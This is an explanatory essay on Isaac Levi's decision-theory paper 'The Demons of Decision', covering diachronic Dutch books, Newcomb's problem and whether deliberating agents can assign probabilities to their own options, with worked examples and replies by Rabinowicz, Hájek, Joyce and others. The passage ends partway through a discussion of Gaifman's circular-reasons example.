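# Isaac Levi's "The Demons of Decision": predictors, act probabilities and diachronic Dutch books

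## What is "The Demons of Decision" about, and what does a reader need to know first?

Isaac Levi's essay "The Demons of Decision" appeared in 1987 in the philosophy journal *The Monist* (volume 70, number 2, pages 193–211). It belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents should choose given what they believe and value. Much of it deals with a trap in which a bookmaker sells an agent some bets, waits for the agent's beliefs to change, then makes another offer. The agent finds each offer acceptable but loses money whatever happens. Several philosophers in the 1980s took this kind of sure loss to show that something was wrong with the agent's way of changing beliefs, but Levi disagreed. Some later authors, including the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, date the essay to 1988 but give the same volume and page numbers.

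Levi (1930–2018) spent most of his career at Columbia University. A rabbi's son, he began training as a rabbi before turning to philosophy. He did his doctoral work at Columbia, taught in Cleveland from 1957, and returned to Columbia in 1970, where he later held the chair named after John Dewey. In *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, the philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld places him in the American pragmatist tradition of Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and Dewey.

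Seidenfeld finds one theme throughout Levi's work, that decision theory is part of large philosophical problems, including some that do not look like problems of choice. Levi's first book, *Gambling with Truth* (1967), treats forming a belief as a choice in which an inquirer weighs the risk of error against the value of new information. In the book, what to believe depends on the inquirer's boldness as well as on the probabilities. Levi's rule is to reject any hypothesis whose probability is below *b*/*k*, where *k* is the number of hypotheses and *b*, between 0 and 1, measures boldness. Suppose an inquirer gives three rival hypotheses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If *b* is 1/2, the threshold is 1/6 and the inquirer rejects only the third. If *b* is 1, the threshold is 1/3 and the inquirer also rejects the second, and so accepts the first at a probability of 0.6.

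### From Descartes' demon to the demons of decision

"The Demons of Decision" opens with René Descartes's *malin génie*, an evil demon powerful enough to deceive a thinker about almost everything. Descartes imagined it in 1641 to ask what the thinker could still know. Levi remarks that philosophers have spent three centuries on defences against this demon, and he likens their zeal to the Reagan administration's military spending against the Communist threat, which he plainly thought a waste. He sympathizes with the skeptics who call the philosophical effort futile, though they have had about as little success as the Pentagon's critics.

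Levi's wider theory of knowledge counts against reading this as the view that nobody knows anything. Erik Olsson's *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (2006) describes the model of inquiry that Levi took from Peirce. In the Cartesian tradition, the logical possibility of error is enough to make a claim doubtful. Peirce replied that people need a positive reason, usually a surprising experience, before they can really doubt what they believe.

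Levi expresses this idea using two of his standard terms. A *full belief* is something an agent takes as settled. A *serious possibility* is anything consistent with the agent's full beliefs. Olsson borrows an example from one of Levi's late books. Before the invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush and his advisers presumably took it as settled that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. For them, it was not a serious possibility that he had none. On Levi's view they had no need to justify the belief to themselves, though they arguably owed the public a justification. The belief was false, as full beliefs can be, and they later gave it up. Likewise, for most people a deceiving demon is a logical possibility but not a serious one, so they have no reason to guard against it.

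Decision theorists imagine powerful tricksters. One is the bookmaker who profits from flaws in an agent's beliefs. Another is the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who has forecast the agent's choice and stocked two boxes with money accordingly.

A good part of the essay is about the bookmaker. Conor Mayo-Wilson, in *Discussion Questions*, assigns pages 193–204 as reading on bets spread over time, and asks students about the unacceptable "rigidity" that Levi thought arguments from such bets entail. Patrick Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, cites page 204 and what follows for a simple reply to the bookmaker: an agent who sees the second bet coming will turn down the first. Brian Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, traces the same objection to the same page, where Levi labels the situation "Case 2". The evidence for most of the rest of Levi's position comes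 from later writings. He returned to sequences of bets in papers of 1991 and 2002, and the case against predicting one's own choices rests on work published from 1989 onward.

### Options, probabilities and expected value

In Levi's usage, an *option* is an act that the agent takes to be under their control at the moment of choice. Someone at a betting window can buy a ticket now. Selling it next week is an option for them today only if they can settle today that they will sell it; otherwise they can only predict whether they will. An option is *admissible* if the agent's principles of choice permit it.

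*Credal probability* is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, used to compare options. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails has a credal probability of 1/2 for heads. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. In Maher's example, a bookmaker lets you bet on either side of a coin toss, and you win $1 if you are right and lose $2 if you are wrong. If your probability for heads is 1/2, a bet on either side has an expected value of ½ × $1 − ½ × $2, or minus 50 cents. Declining has an expected value of zero, so you should decline.

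Levi thought that a rational agent need not have an exact probability for every proposition. An agent in suspense might treat any probability for A between 0.4 and 0.6 as permissible. A ticket that pays $20 if A is true is worth $8 at 0.4 and $12 at 0.6, so buying it for $9 loses $1 on average at the lower probability and gains $3 at the higher one. An option passes Levi's test, which he called E-admissibility, if it has the highest expected value on at least one permissible probability (and, where values are unsettled too, at least one permissible scale of value). Buying and refusing both pass here. Seidenfeld stresses that suspense differs from imprecision, where an agent is committed to an exact number but has failed to work it out. The standard betting arguments assume that the agent has one probability for each proposition.

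### Betting rates and the synchronic Dutch book

Rabinowicz uses prices to measure that number. Suppose a bet costs $9 and pays a stake of $20 if A is true. If the agent is equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price, the agent considers it fair, and the *betting rate* for A is the price divided by the stake, which is 9/20, or 0.45. In the argument, this rate is identified with the agent's probability for A, on the assumption that the rate stays the same whatever the stake. That is reasonable while the sums are small enough that value is proportional to money.

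A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee the agent a loss. It is *synchronic* if the bookmaker offers all the bets at once. Let A and B be propositions that cannot both be true, such as that one horse wins a race and that another horse wins it. The laws of probability require the probability of "A or B" to equal the sum of their probabilities. Rabinowicz imagines an agent who assigns probability 1/2 to A, 1/2 to B, and only 3/4 to "A or B".

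Every bet has a stake of $20. The bookmaker sells this agent bets on A and on B for $10 each, and buys from the agent a bet on "A or B" for $15. Every price matches the agent's betting rate.

| What happens | Bet on A, bought for $10 | Bet on B, bought for $10 | Bet on "A or B", sold for $15 | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | +$10 | −$10 | −$5 | −$5 |
| B is true | −$10 | +$10 | −$5 | −$5 |
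| Neither is true | −$10 | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 |

The agent loses $5, a quarter of the stake, in every row. The two tickets the agent bought pay out in exactly the cases where the agent has to pay on the ticket sold, so the payouts cancel. The loss is the difference between the $20 the agent paid for the two tickets and the $15 received for the one sold.

Skyrms points out that the bookmaker can pay the agent a small premium on each transaction, which answers the objection that an agent has no positive reason to take a merely fair bet. A premium of one dollar on each of the three bets makes them all strictly attractive, and the agent still loses $2 for certain.

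The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1926 that a "cunning bettor" could exploit anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned this only in passing, and philosophers still dispute what he meant to show by it. Bruno de Finetti later proved the general result. As Skyrms states it, degrees of belief are safe from a Dutch book if and only if they obey the finitely additive laws of probability.

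Rabinowicz reports that Levi gave a reason in 2002 for taking a bookmaker's profit to show that the agent is irrational. The agent in the table could have refused all three bets and would then have been better off however the race went. Choosing an option when another available one is better in every possible case is a failure of rationality if anything is.

Rabinowicz finds the argument less convincing. The agent loses only by deciding on the bets one at a time, and would turn them down if she considered them together. So he thinks the argument shows only that an agent should obey the laws of probability if she wants to decide on bets separately without risking a sure loss. He does believe that rationality requires those laws, but he doesn't base this on betting arguments. Still, he concedes that it would be "extremely unrealistic" to imagine an agent who can decide on each bet but not on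 all of them together. This concession is enough for Levi's answer, because it means the agent can refuse the whole package.

### Learning, and the rule of conditionalization

*Conditionalization* is a rule for changing probabilities over time. It says that when you learn exactly E, your new probability for A should equal your old probability for A given E, which is your old probability for "A and E" divided by your old probability for E. For example, before a fair die is rolled, a six has a probability of 1/6 and an even number has a probability of 1/2, so the probability of a six given an even number is 1/3. If you then learn only that the number is even, your new probability for a six should be 1/3. In Levi's terms, you have added the full belief that the number is even, and an odd number is no longer a serious possibility.

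A synchronic Dutch book can enforce the first half of this, the part about division. It uses a conditional bet, in which the bookmaker refunds the price if the condition fails. Suppose an agent has the usual probabilities for the die but treats 1/2 as the fair rate for a six given an even number. The agent will pay $6 for a conditional bet at that rate with a stake of $12, sell a plain bet on a six for $2 with a stake of $12, and buy a bet on an even number for $3 with a stake of $6. Together, these bets lose the agent $1 whatever the roll. On a six, the three results are +$6, −$10 and +$3. On a two or a four, they are −$6, +$2 and +$3. On an odd number, the conditional bet is refunded and the other two bring +$2 and −$3.

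However, all three bets are offered before the roll. They determine what the agent's conditional betting rate should be now, but don't limit the probability that the agent adopts tomorrow, after learning that the number is even. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage moved from the present conditional probability to the later one with little discussion, describing a conditional probability as the one a person would assign after observing that the condition held. Ian Hacking objected in 1967 that Savage's arguments did not justify this "dynamic assumption".

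In Levi's view, an agent can give up a full belief as well as gain one through learning. Seidenfeld describes two inquirers who are each certain of something the other denies. If they respect each other's opinion, both can give up their certainty, leave the matter open, and investigate it together. Conditionalization doesn't apply to this change because it works by adding what one has learned, and neither inquirer has learned a new fact.

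### Two questions

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice, so the agent seems to need some view of how they will choose. In his 2007 paper *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi maintained that agents should assign no credal probability to the options they are deliberating about, and he thanked Seidenfeld and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn for pushing him to that conclusion. If he was right, some well-known decision problems require a probability that the agent cannot have.

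Another question is whether an agent must bind their future beliefs to a rule. Levi rejected what he called confirmational tenacity, which Skyrms describes as the doctrine that conditionalization is the only legitimate way to update. Those who hold that rationality requires conditionalization need an argument that relates an agent's beliefs at different times. The best-known candidate is the diachronic Dutch book, in which the bookmaker makes the last offer after the agent's beliefs have changed.

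## What does a predictor have to tell the chooser in Newcomb's problem?

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print. In the usual version, a chooser faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) gives the predictor a record good enough for the chooser to believe that this forecast too is "almost certainly" correct.

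### Two ways to work out the expected value

In evidential decision theory, you weigh each payoff by its probability given that you perform the act. The million is in the box exactly when the predictor forecast one-boxing, so the two expected values are:

V(one-box) = P(one-boxing forecast, given that you one-box) × $1,000,000

V(two-box) = P(one-boxing forecast, given that you two-box) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

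Suppose the forecast has a 90% chance of being right whichever choice you make. The probability that the opaque box contains the million is then 0.9 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take both. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, calculate an expected payoff of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. According to Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above 0.5005. Nozick had thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if its accuracy were 0.6. Neal thinks that many people would still take one.

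In causal decision theory, you weigh the payoffs by how likely the million is to be there already, without treating your choice as evidence about it. Let *q* be your probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing:

U(one-box) = *q* × $1,000,000

U(two-box) = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is, because nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box.

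Nozick supported this side with a story about a man called Joe, which Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe's father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to a taste for academic life, and Tom did not. Joe would prefer an academic career, but becoming an athlete would be evidence that Tom is his father, and so good news about his health. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since Joe can't change who his father is.

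### Which probability is 90%?

Levi's objection arises before any choice between these two theories. He raised it in *Newcomb's many problems* (*Theory and Decision*, 1975; reprinted in a 1978 collection), twelve years before "The Demons of Decision". According to Schmidtz and Wright, he noted that "the predictor is right 90% of the time" can naturally be understood to mean that 90% of the people forecast to one-box do so. That is the probability of a choice given a forecast, but the evidential formula needs the probability of a forecast given a choice. Levi proved that the first does not entail the second.

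To get from one to the other, the chooser needs *q*. If the predictor is 90% reliable in Levi's sense for both forecasts, people one-box in two ways. Either the predictor forecast it and was right, with probability 0.9*q*, or the predictor forecast two-boxing and was wrong, with probability 0.1(1 − *q*). Adding these gives:

P(one-box) = 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*

The probability that the million is there, given that you one-box, is the probability of both divided by the probability that you one-box, or 0.9*q*/(0.1 + 0.8*q*). If you two-box, it is 0.1*q*/(0.9 − 0.8*q*).

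The table shows the results for three values of *q*, with the sum in the clear box raised to $100,000 to make the effect easy to see.

| | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that you one-box | 0.108 | 0.5 | 0.892 |
| Probability of the million if you one-box | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Probability of the million if you two-box | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.917 |
| Evidential value of one-boxing | about $83,300 | $900,000 | about $998,900 |
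| Evidential value of two-boxing | about $101,100 | $200,000 | about $1,016,700 |

The predictor is equally reliable in all three columns, yet the advice changes. To see why, take 1,000 choosers with *q* at 0.01. The predictor expects 10 of them to one-box, and 9 do. Of the other 990, 99 one-box anyway. So only 9 of the 108 one-boxers find the million. Most one-boxers are people the predictor got wrong, because it forecast two-boxing so often.

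With these sums, two-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever *q* is below about 0.012 or above about 0.988. Someone who is already nearly sure of the forecast learns little about it from their own choice, so the $100,000 determines which option has the higher value. With the usual $1,000, two-boxing can still have the higher value, but at the low end *q* must be below about 1 in 8,900. Whenever two-boxing has the higher evidential value, evidential and causal theorists both recommend it.

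Neal describes the 1975 paper a little differently, saying that Levi took reliability to mean the overall share of correct forecasts. This definition leaves even more unspecified. If 99% of people two-box, a predictor who always forecasts two-boxing is right 99% of the time but is never right about a one-boxer.

A predictor who is right 90% of the time overall may not be equally accurate about people who one-box and people who two-box. This is easy to miss if you draw up the decision in terms of whether the predictor is right or wrong, as some one-boxers do. Giving the "right" column a probability of 0.9 makes one-boxing seem better, but it assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about both groups.

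### Levi's verdict

In 2007, Levi still took reliability to be the probability of the choice given the forecast. His argument now relied mainly on the fact that once the chooser has a value for *q*, the laws of probability supply a probability for the chooser's own act, as in the formula P(one-box) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*. Levi held that people shouldn't assign such probabilities while deliberating, because probabilities are for evaluating options and these would be useless for that. On this view, the evidential calculation needs a number that the chooser shouldn't have. He concluded that Newcomb cases "are not proper decision problems" and can't show a conflict between causal decision theory and its rivals.

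Levi meant this as a criticism of both camps. Evidential theory usually follows Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which assigns a probability to every proposition, including propositions about what the agent is about to do. Levi found that unacceptable. Causal theorists claim that their advice sometimes differs from that of Savage's older theory. If the advice is always the same, Levi asked, "why all the fuss?" The theories he was willing to keep evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option, and assign no probability to the option itself.

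The philosopher James Joyce replied in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002) that causal decision theory doesn't force agents to predict their own acts. This is clearly right in Newcomb's problem, at least. Two-boxing is $1,000 better at every value of *q*, so a causal theorist can recommend it without assigning *q* a value.

Peter Slezak's *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006) lists several philosophers who, like Levi, reject the problem. They take what Slezak calls the "no box" view, that the problem is ill-formed or incoherent and has no right answer. Jeffrey had joined them by 2004. Their reasons vary, and some find a regress or a contradiction in the story. Levi's objection is narrower because it depends on how the story describes the predictor's reliability.

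### Stipulating the other probability

An obvious way out is to stipulate the probability that the evidential formula needs, as Neal does. In his version, the predictor has the same chance of being right about people who take one box as about people who take two, so *q* drops out of the evidential calculation. If that chance is 90%, then even with $100,000 in the clear box, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $200,000, however common one-boxers are. In reply to Levi's charge that the problem has no determinate solution, Neal says that equal accuracy is the natural requirement because it concerns the predictor's skill rather than the mix of people who turn up. Schmidtz and Wright call it the standard reading.

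In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz allows an agent to have a probability for the million given one-boxing but none for one-boxing itself. This is his answer to a worry he credits to Spohn. The usual ratio for a conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so it is undefined if the condition is an act with no probability. Rabinowicz accepts such gaps if they could in principle be filled in some consistent way. Here they can be, since any act probability is compatible with a predictor who is right about 90% of each group. Jeffrey's original theory doesn't allow gaps, so an evidential theorist who takes this route has to weaken it.

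Levi granted in 2007 that a theory of this kind survives his argument, which makes his conclusion about Newcomb's problem too strong. Under the stipulation, weighing consequences by their probability given the act favours one-boxing, while causal theory favours two-boxing. The two theories therefore give conflicting advice even though neither uses a probability for the chooser's own act. Levi's objection defeats the evidential calculation when the chooser knows only how often forecasts of each kind come true, but the standard problem gives the probability of each forecast given the act.

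Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, make the related charge that the story doesn't specify which game the chooser is playing. They model the problem with Bayes nets, diagrams showing which probabilities depend on which, and argue that the case for one box and the case for two assume different nets. Neal replies that on one of their two readings the forecast and the choice are statistically independent, so the predictor has no skill. He thinks a causal theorist need not accept this reading, because the choice can be good evidence about the forecast without affecting it, and only the effect matters in the causal formula.

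### When the chooser knows too much

Rabinowicz points out a drawback of the stipulation. An agent's definite probabilities in both directions are generally enough to fix the act probability. Let *a* be the probability of one-boxing, and suppose the predictor is 90% reliable in both senses. Levi's sense gives *a* = 0.1 + 0.8*q*, as before, and the stipulated sense gives *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*a*. The only solution is *a* = *q* = 0.5. So a chooser who thinks that "90% reliable" is true in both senses assigns a probability of exactly one half to their own act, perhaps without noticing. An infallible predictor is an exception, because both equations reduce to *a* = *q*, which any value satisfies.

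A complete record of past games contains both kinds of reliability, and it also shows how many people one-boxed. To follow Levi's rule, a chooser has to use the record of how well the predictor did with one-boxers and with two-boxers, but not treat the size of each group as a guide to their own choice. This is coherent, since people making up their minds often do set aside how others like them have chosen. But the chooser can't ignore everything in the record that bears on the forecast. This matters for Neal's conditions, which require that nothing the chooser knows should alter the predictor's chance of being right, given the choice.

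Neal illustrates how this can fail with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and her classmates have just jeered at someone for taking one box. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The story seems meant to make fun of her. Neal points out that she could have worked out before choosing that the box was empty, since she knew what Cassandra had asked and how philosophy students choose. One-boxing would only have cost her the $1,000. She is in much the same position as the chooser with *q* at 0.01, who faces a reliable predictor but learns almost nothing from choosing.

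Neal tries to repair the case by supposing that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and has heard nothing about her classmates' opinions. She might then infer from her own choice how philosophy students tend to choose, and so what Cassandra predicted. But if she thinks her background makes her atypical, this repair fails too, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still be very bad at predicting former intelligence officers.

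Neal believes that someone with enough money and few scruples could build a predictor that avoids these problems by sorting people into categories and forecasting from how each category has chosen before. The forecasts would be far from perfect, but their accuracy only has to exceed 0.5005. In such cases he argues for taking both boxes. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. If such a simulation is conscious, choosers couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulated one. Because a choice made inside the simulation affects what goes into the box, he recommends one-boxing in that case on causal grounds.

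In one of Neal's examples, half of all choosers use a random device that makes them one-box with probability 0.8, and the other half use one that makes them one-box with probability 0.2. A predictor who knows which device each person uses, and forecasts the more likely act, is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a chooser who has settled on the 0.8 device can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing and that the million is there. Two-boxing then pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000, so evidential theorists should agree with causal theorists that the chooser should take both boxes. In this example, once choosers know the probability of their own act, the act gives them no further evidence about the forecast. However, Levi's rule is about people who are still deliberating, and this chooser has already left the decision to a random device.

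## Can people assign probabilities to the options they are deciding between?

Levi's verdict on Newcomb's problem rests on a general rule about choice, which he summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". While you are deciding between one box and two, you shouldn't assign a probability to taking one box, even though you don't yet know what you will do and probabilities are the usual way to describe uncertainty. The rule applies only to the choice you are making now. Levi allows your friends to estimate how likely you are to take one box, and he allows you to make similar estimates about choices you will face next week.

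### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

The slogan covers two claims. According to the *weak thesis*, every option must remain a serious possibility while you are deliberating. If you are certain that you won't order the fish, then on this view the fish is no longer an option for you, even if the waiter would bring it. Levi had defended a version of this thesis by 1986, the year before "The Demons of Decision".

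According to the *strong thesis*, you shouldn't assign a credal probability to any of your options. You can be sure that you will order something on the menu, but you shouldn't think it 30% likely that you will order the fish. You may still assign probabilities to what will happen if you order it.

Rabinowicz states the weak thesis as a ban on giving any option a probability of 0 or 1. Levi thought this slightly wrong, because something with probability 0 can still be possible. If you toss a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but a sequence in which it never settles is still possible. Levi's criterion is whether you have ruled the option out.

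The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for many things besides your options. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, the philosopher Alan Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. Suppose he thinks his wife is 90% likely to worry if he picks Iraq, 10% if he picks Italy, and 30% overall. Then his probability *p* for picking Iraq must satisfy 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.3, which makes *p* one quarter. To avoid assigning a probability to his own choice, he must give up the 30%. Hájek counts this against the thesis, but Levi and Spohn both accepted this consequence.

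Levi thought that game theory would have to change too. Robert Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium, and he assumed that they start with shared probabilities for every combination of their actions. Each player then has a probability for their own action, which the strong thesis forbids. Rabinowicz doubts that the thesis would do much damage to game theory in general, but he admits he doesn't know how to repair this result.

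### Spohn's two arguments

The strong thesis goes back to Spohn's *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977). One of his arguments is that act probabilities are not needed for making a decision. To evaluate an option, you need to know how likely its possible results are if you choose it, and how much you would like them. You then choose the option you like most, however likely you were to choose it.

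His other argument is about bets. Normally, whether you should accept a small bet depends on the ratio of its price to its stake. Suppose that option *a* is worth 10 to you and option *b* is worth 6, and someone offers you a bet that you will choose *b*. In an example that Rabinowicz uses to explain Spohn, the bet costs 10 and pays 15. Taking it and doing *b* gives you 6 + 5 = 11, which is more than the 10 you would get from *a*, so you should take the bet and do *b*. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, doing *b* with the bet is worth only 8, so you should refuse it and do *a*. The price is two thirds of the stake both times, but you should take the bet only if its net gain exceeds 4, the amount by which *a* is better than *b*. No single betting rate describes your attitude, so if probabilities are betting rates, you have no probability for *b*.

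### Levi's argument step by step

Levi published a different betting argument in 1989 and 1991, after "The Demons of Decision", and restated it in 2007. Suppose *a* is still worth 10 and *b* is still worth 6, and you can buy a bet that pays 5 if you choose *a*. You have four options, because you decide on the act and the bet together. The table shows what each option is worth at three prices for the bet.

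| | Bet costs 3 | Bet costs 5 | Bet costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do *a* and take the bet | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Do *a* and refuse the bet | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do *b* and take the bet | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Do *b* and refuse the bet | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Doing *a* and taking the bet is at least as good as any other option if the bet's price is 5 or less, and above 5 you should refuse the bet. The most you should pay is therefore 5, the whole stake, so your betting rate for *a* is 1.

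Levi then supposes that this rate is also your degree of belief. If so, you are certain that you will do *a*, so *b* is no longer a serious possibility and, by the weak thesis, no longer an option. The same thing happens with more than two options. If *a* and *b* are both worth 10 and *c* is worth 6, you should pay the full stake for a bet on "*a* or *b*", and *c* is no longer an option.

Only the admissible options are left, so principles of choice, which are supposed to be used to reject options, have nothing to reject. Levi called this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice".

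Levi acknowledged in 2007 that this argument doesn't show act probabilities to be incoherent. If you use them to evaluate options, rational choice becomes empty because its principles never exclude any option, but you could accept that without contradiction. You could also have act probabilities and never use them to calculate expected values, but then they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". Levi admitted that his earlier versions of the argument hadn't stated the assumption that probabilities are betting rates, and said he couldn't blame Rabinowicz for missing it.

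### Does the price measure a belief?

Rabinowicz's main objection is that Levi prices the bet only in combination with *a*. He compares this to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but wouldn't accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. In the same way, you might gladly do *a* and pay 5 for the bet, yet refuse to pay 5 for the bet on its own if you had any doubt that you would do *a*, because at best you would break even and you could lose 5. Rabinowicz thinks your betting rate for *a*, if you have one, depends only on the price you would pay for the bet on its own.

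Levi replied that such doubt can't arise in his example, since you choose the act and the bet as a package and take both to be under your control. If you had to consider the bet on its own, you would be treating the act as outside your control. You could then assign the act a probability, but you wouldn't be deliberating about it.

This answers the objection for the four options, but it also makes the price a poor measure of belief. You would pay 5 for the bet because you can make sure you win it. Levi considers only what you would pay, and selling gives a different answer. If you could sell the same bet, you should accept any price above 4 and then do *b*, which would bring you 6 plus the price. So at 4.50 you would be willing to take either side of the bet and then do whichever act made your side win. This problem doesn't arise if the stake is 4 or less, because the bet is then too small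 to make *b* the better choice.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why bets fail to reveal how likely you think you are to choose an option. They compare the gambles open to you to a row of switches. How you set them reveals what you believe about trains, horses or the weather. But if someone pays you for setting a switch a certain way, you have a new reason to set it that way, and your choice doesn't reveal how likely you thought you were to do so.

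Hájek makes a similar point with an everyday example. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. He concludes that betting rates and probabilities can differ whenever a bet affects the thing you are betting on. He adds that Levi ought to agree, because the agent in Levi's "The Demons of Decision" turns down a seemingly fair bet because she foresees a loss. Levi had already told Rabinowicz in 2007 that betting rates depend on the context in which someone offers the bet.

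Levi and Rabinowicz disagree less here than they seem to. Rabinowicz concedes that if probabilities must equal betting rates, a deliberating agent has none for the available options. Levi's argument establishes no more than this once its assumption is made explicit. Rabinowicz prefers to give up the assumption that probabilities must equal betting rates, and he suggests another way to measure act probabilities. The agent agrees to bet on their own act at a fixed price without knowing whether they will have to buy the bet or sell it, so the bet gives them no added incentive to do the act or avoid it. He grants that people are hardly ever so completely ignorant of which side they will be on, and that an agent following Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty would decline the bet.

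### Ties, and agents who are still thinking

Rabinowicz also argues that Levi's reasoning proves too much. Suppose *a* and *b* are both worth 10. You lose nothing by paying 5 for the bet on *a* and doing *a*, or by paying 5 for a similar bet on *b* and doing *b*. Each option then seems to have a betting rate of 1, but you can't coherently be certain of both.

Levi replied that only "*a* or *b*" has a rate of 1. Anyone who paid 5 for each bet would spend 10 and get back 5, and a tie between the options doesn't settle how much to pay for a bet on either one. But Rabinowicz lets the agent take only one of the bets. Levi found the price for *a* by asking what you would pay if you were free to do *a*, and the same test now gives 5 for each bet. He doesn't explain why the test should stop working when the value of *b* rises from 6 to 10. Still, this objection doesn't show that people can assign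 probabilities to their own options. As Rabinowicz notes, if the two rates contradict each other and probabilities must equal rates, the strong thesis follows without the weak one.

Hájek argues that being certain you will choose rationally does not rule out any of your options, because you may not yet know which choice is rational. That is why you are deliberating. If you are sure that you will pick the better wine but are still comparing the red and the white, both remain possible. Levi could answer that an ideally rational agent sees the better option immediately. Hájek responds that such an agent has no need to deliberate, so the assumption of ideal rationality is what rules out deliberation.

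Levi's example supposes that you already know that *a* is worth more than *b*, which seriously limits his argument. Until you have worked out which option is worth more, you can't tell that the bet on *a* is worth the full stake, so the argument doesn't apply. It applies best when you have compared the options but haven't yet chosen.

Hájek also rejects the weak thesis. You can be certain that you will choose the red wine and still be able to choose the white. The white is then still an option, and you can still use a principle of choice to rank it below the red.

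### What act probabilities might be for

Suppose that yesterday you had good evidence that you would order the fish, and thought it 80% likely. You still remember that evidence when you open the menu. Rabinowicz asks why you should now give up the estimate if it does no harm. Hájek adds that the estimate would have to disappear when you began to deliberate and return when you finished, and neither change would happen by conditionalization. This wouldn't trouble Levi much, since he allowed people to change their beliefs in other ways. But he also held that a change in belief must be justified by the agent's goals, and Hájek doubts that Levi could justify this one. Levi's best answer is that using the estimate would leave principles of choice with no options to rule out. This is a stronger reason to set the estimate aside while you choose than to stop having it.

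Rabinowicz thinks estimating how likely you are to choose an option may even help. If an option looks unattractive and you are unlikely to choose it, you can save time by not thinking about it much. Spohn objected that this treats decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate, which he thinks it isn't.

*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) presents a harder case for Levi, based on an example by the philosopher Andy Egan. You are aiming a gun at King Alfred. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −10, and not shooting 0. Among people in your position, 30% have a brain lesion that makes them miss. The lesion also makes them bolder, so 70% of those with it shoot, compared with 10% of those without it.

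In causal decision theory, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on your initial probabilities, so the theory seems to recommend it. But 75% of the people who shoot have the lesion, so the more you lean towards shooting, the more likely it is that you would miss. Joyce holds that you shouldn't act on the initial value until you have taken this into account. As you do, your probabilities of shooting and of having the lesion change together, until the lesion has a probability of one half and both options are worth 0. Your probability of shooting is then 0.4, on the method of updating that Joyce prefers. He now gives act probabilities a role in deliberation, though in 2002 he had called them "a kind of epiphenomena in decision theory".

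Levi could avoid using act probabilities even here, because he was willing to value an option by how likely its results are given that you choose it. By that method, shooting is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5, so you should not shoot. The calculation uses no probability that you will shoot. So in this example, act probabilities are useful to someone who already accepts the causal formula, which Levi didn't.

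### Reasons that go in a circle

The logician Haim Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, reaches conclusions like Levi's and Spohn's without using bets. In one of his stories, Eve is deciding whether to lend a friend $1,000. Cassandra, an excellent judge of people, warns her that he probably won't repay it and predicts that Eve will lend it anyway. Eve combines her own probabilities with Cassandra's. If she gives Cassandra's a weight of 0.8, lending has a negative expected value, so she should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra's prediction about Eve wrong and reduce the weight of Cassandra's probabilities to 0.7. Lending would then have a positive expected value, so Eve should lend. But lending would prove that prediction right and increase the weight again, making refusal the better choice.

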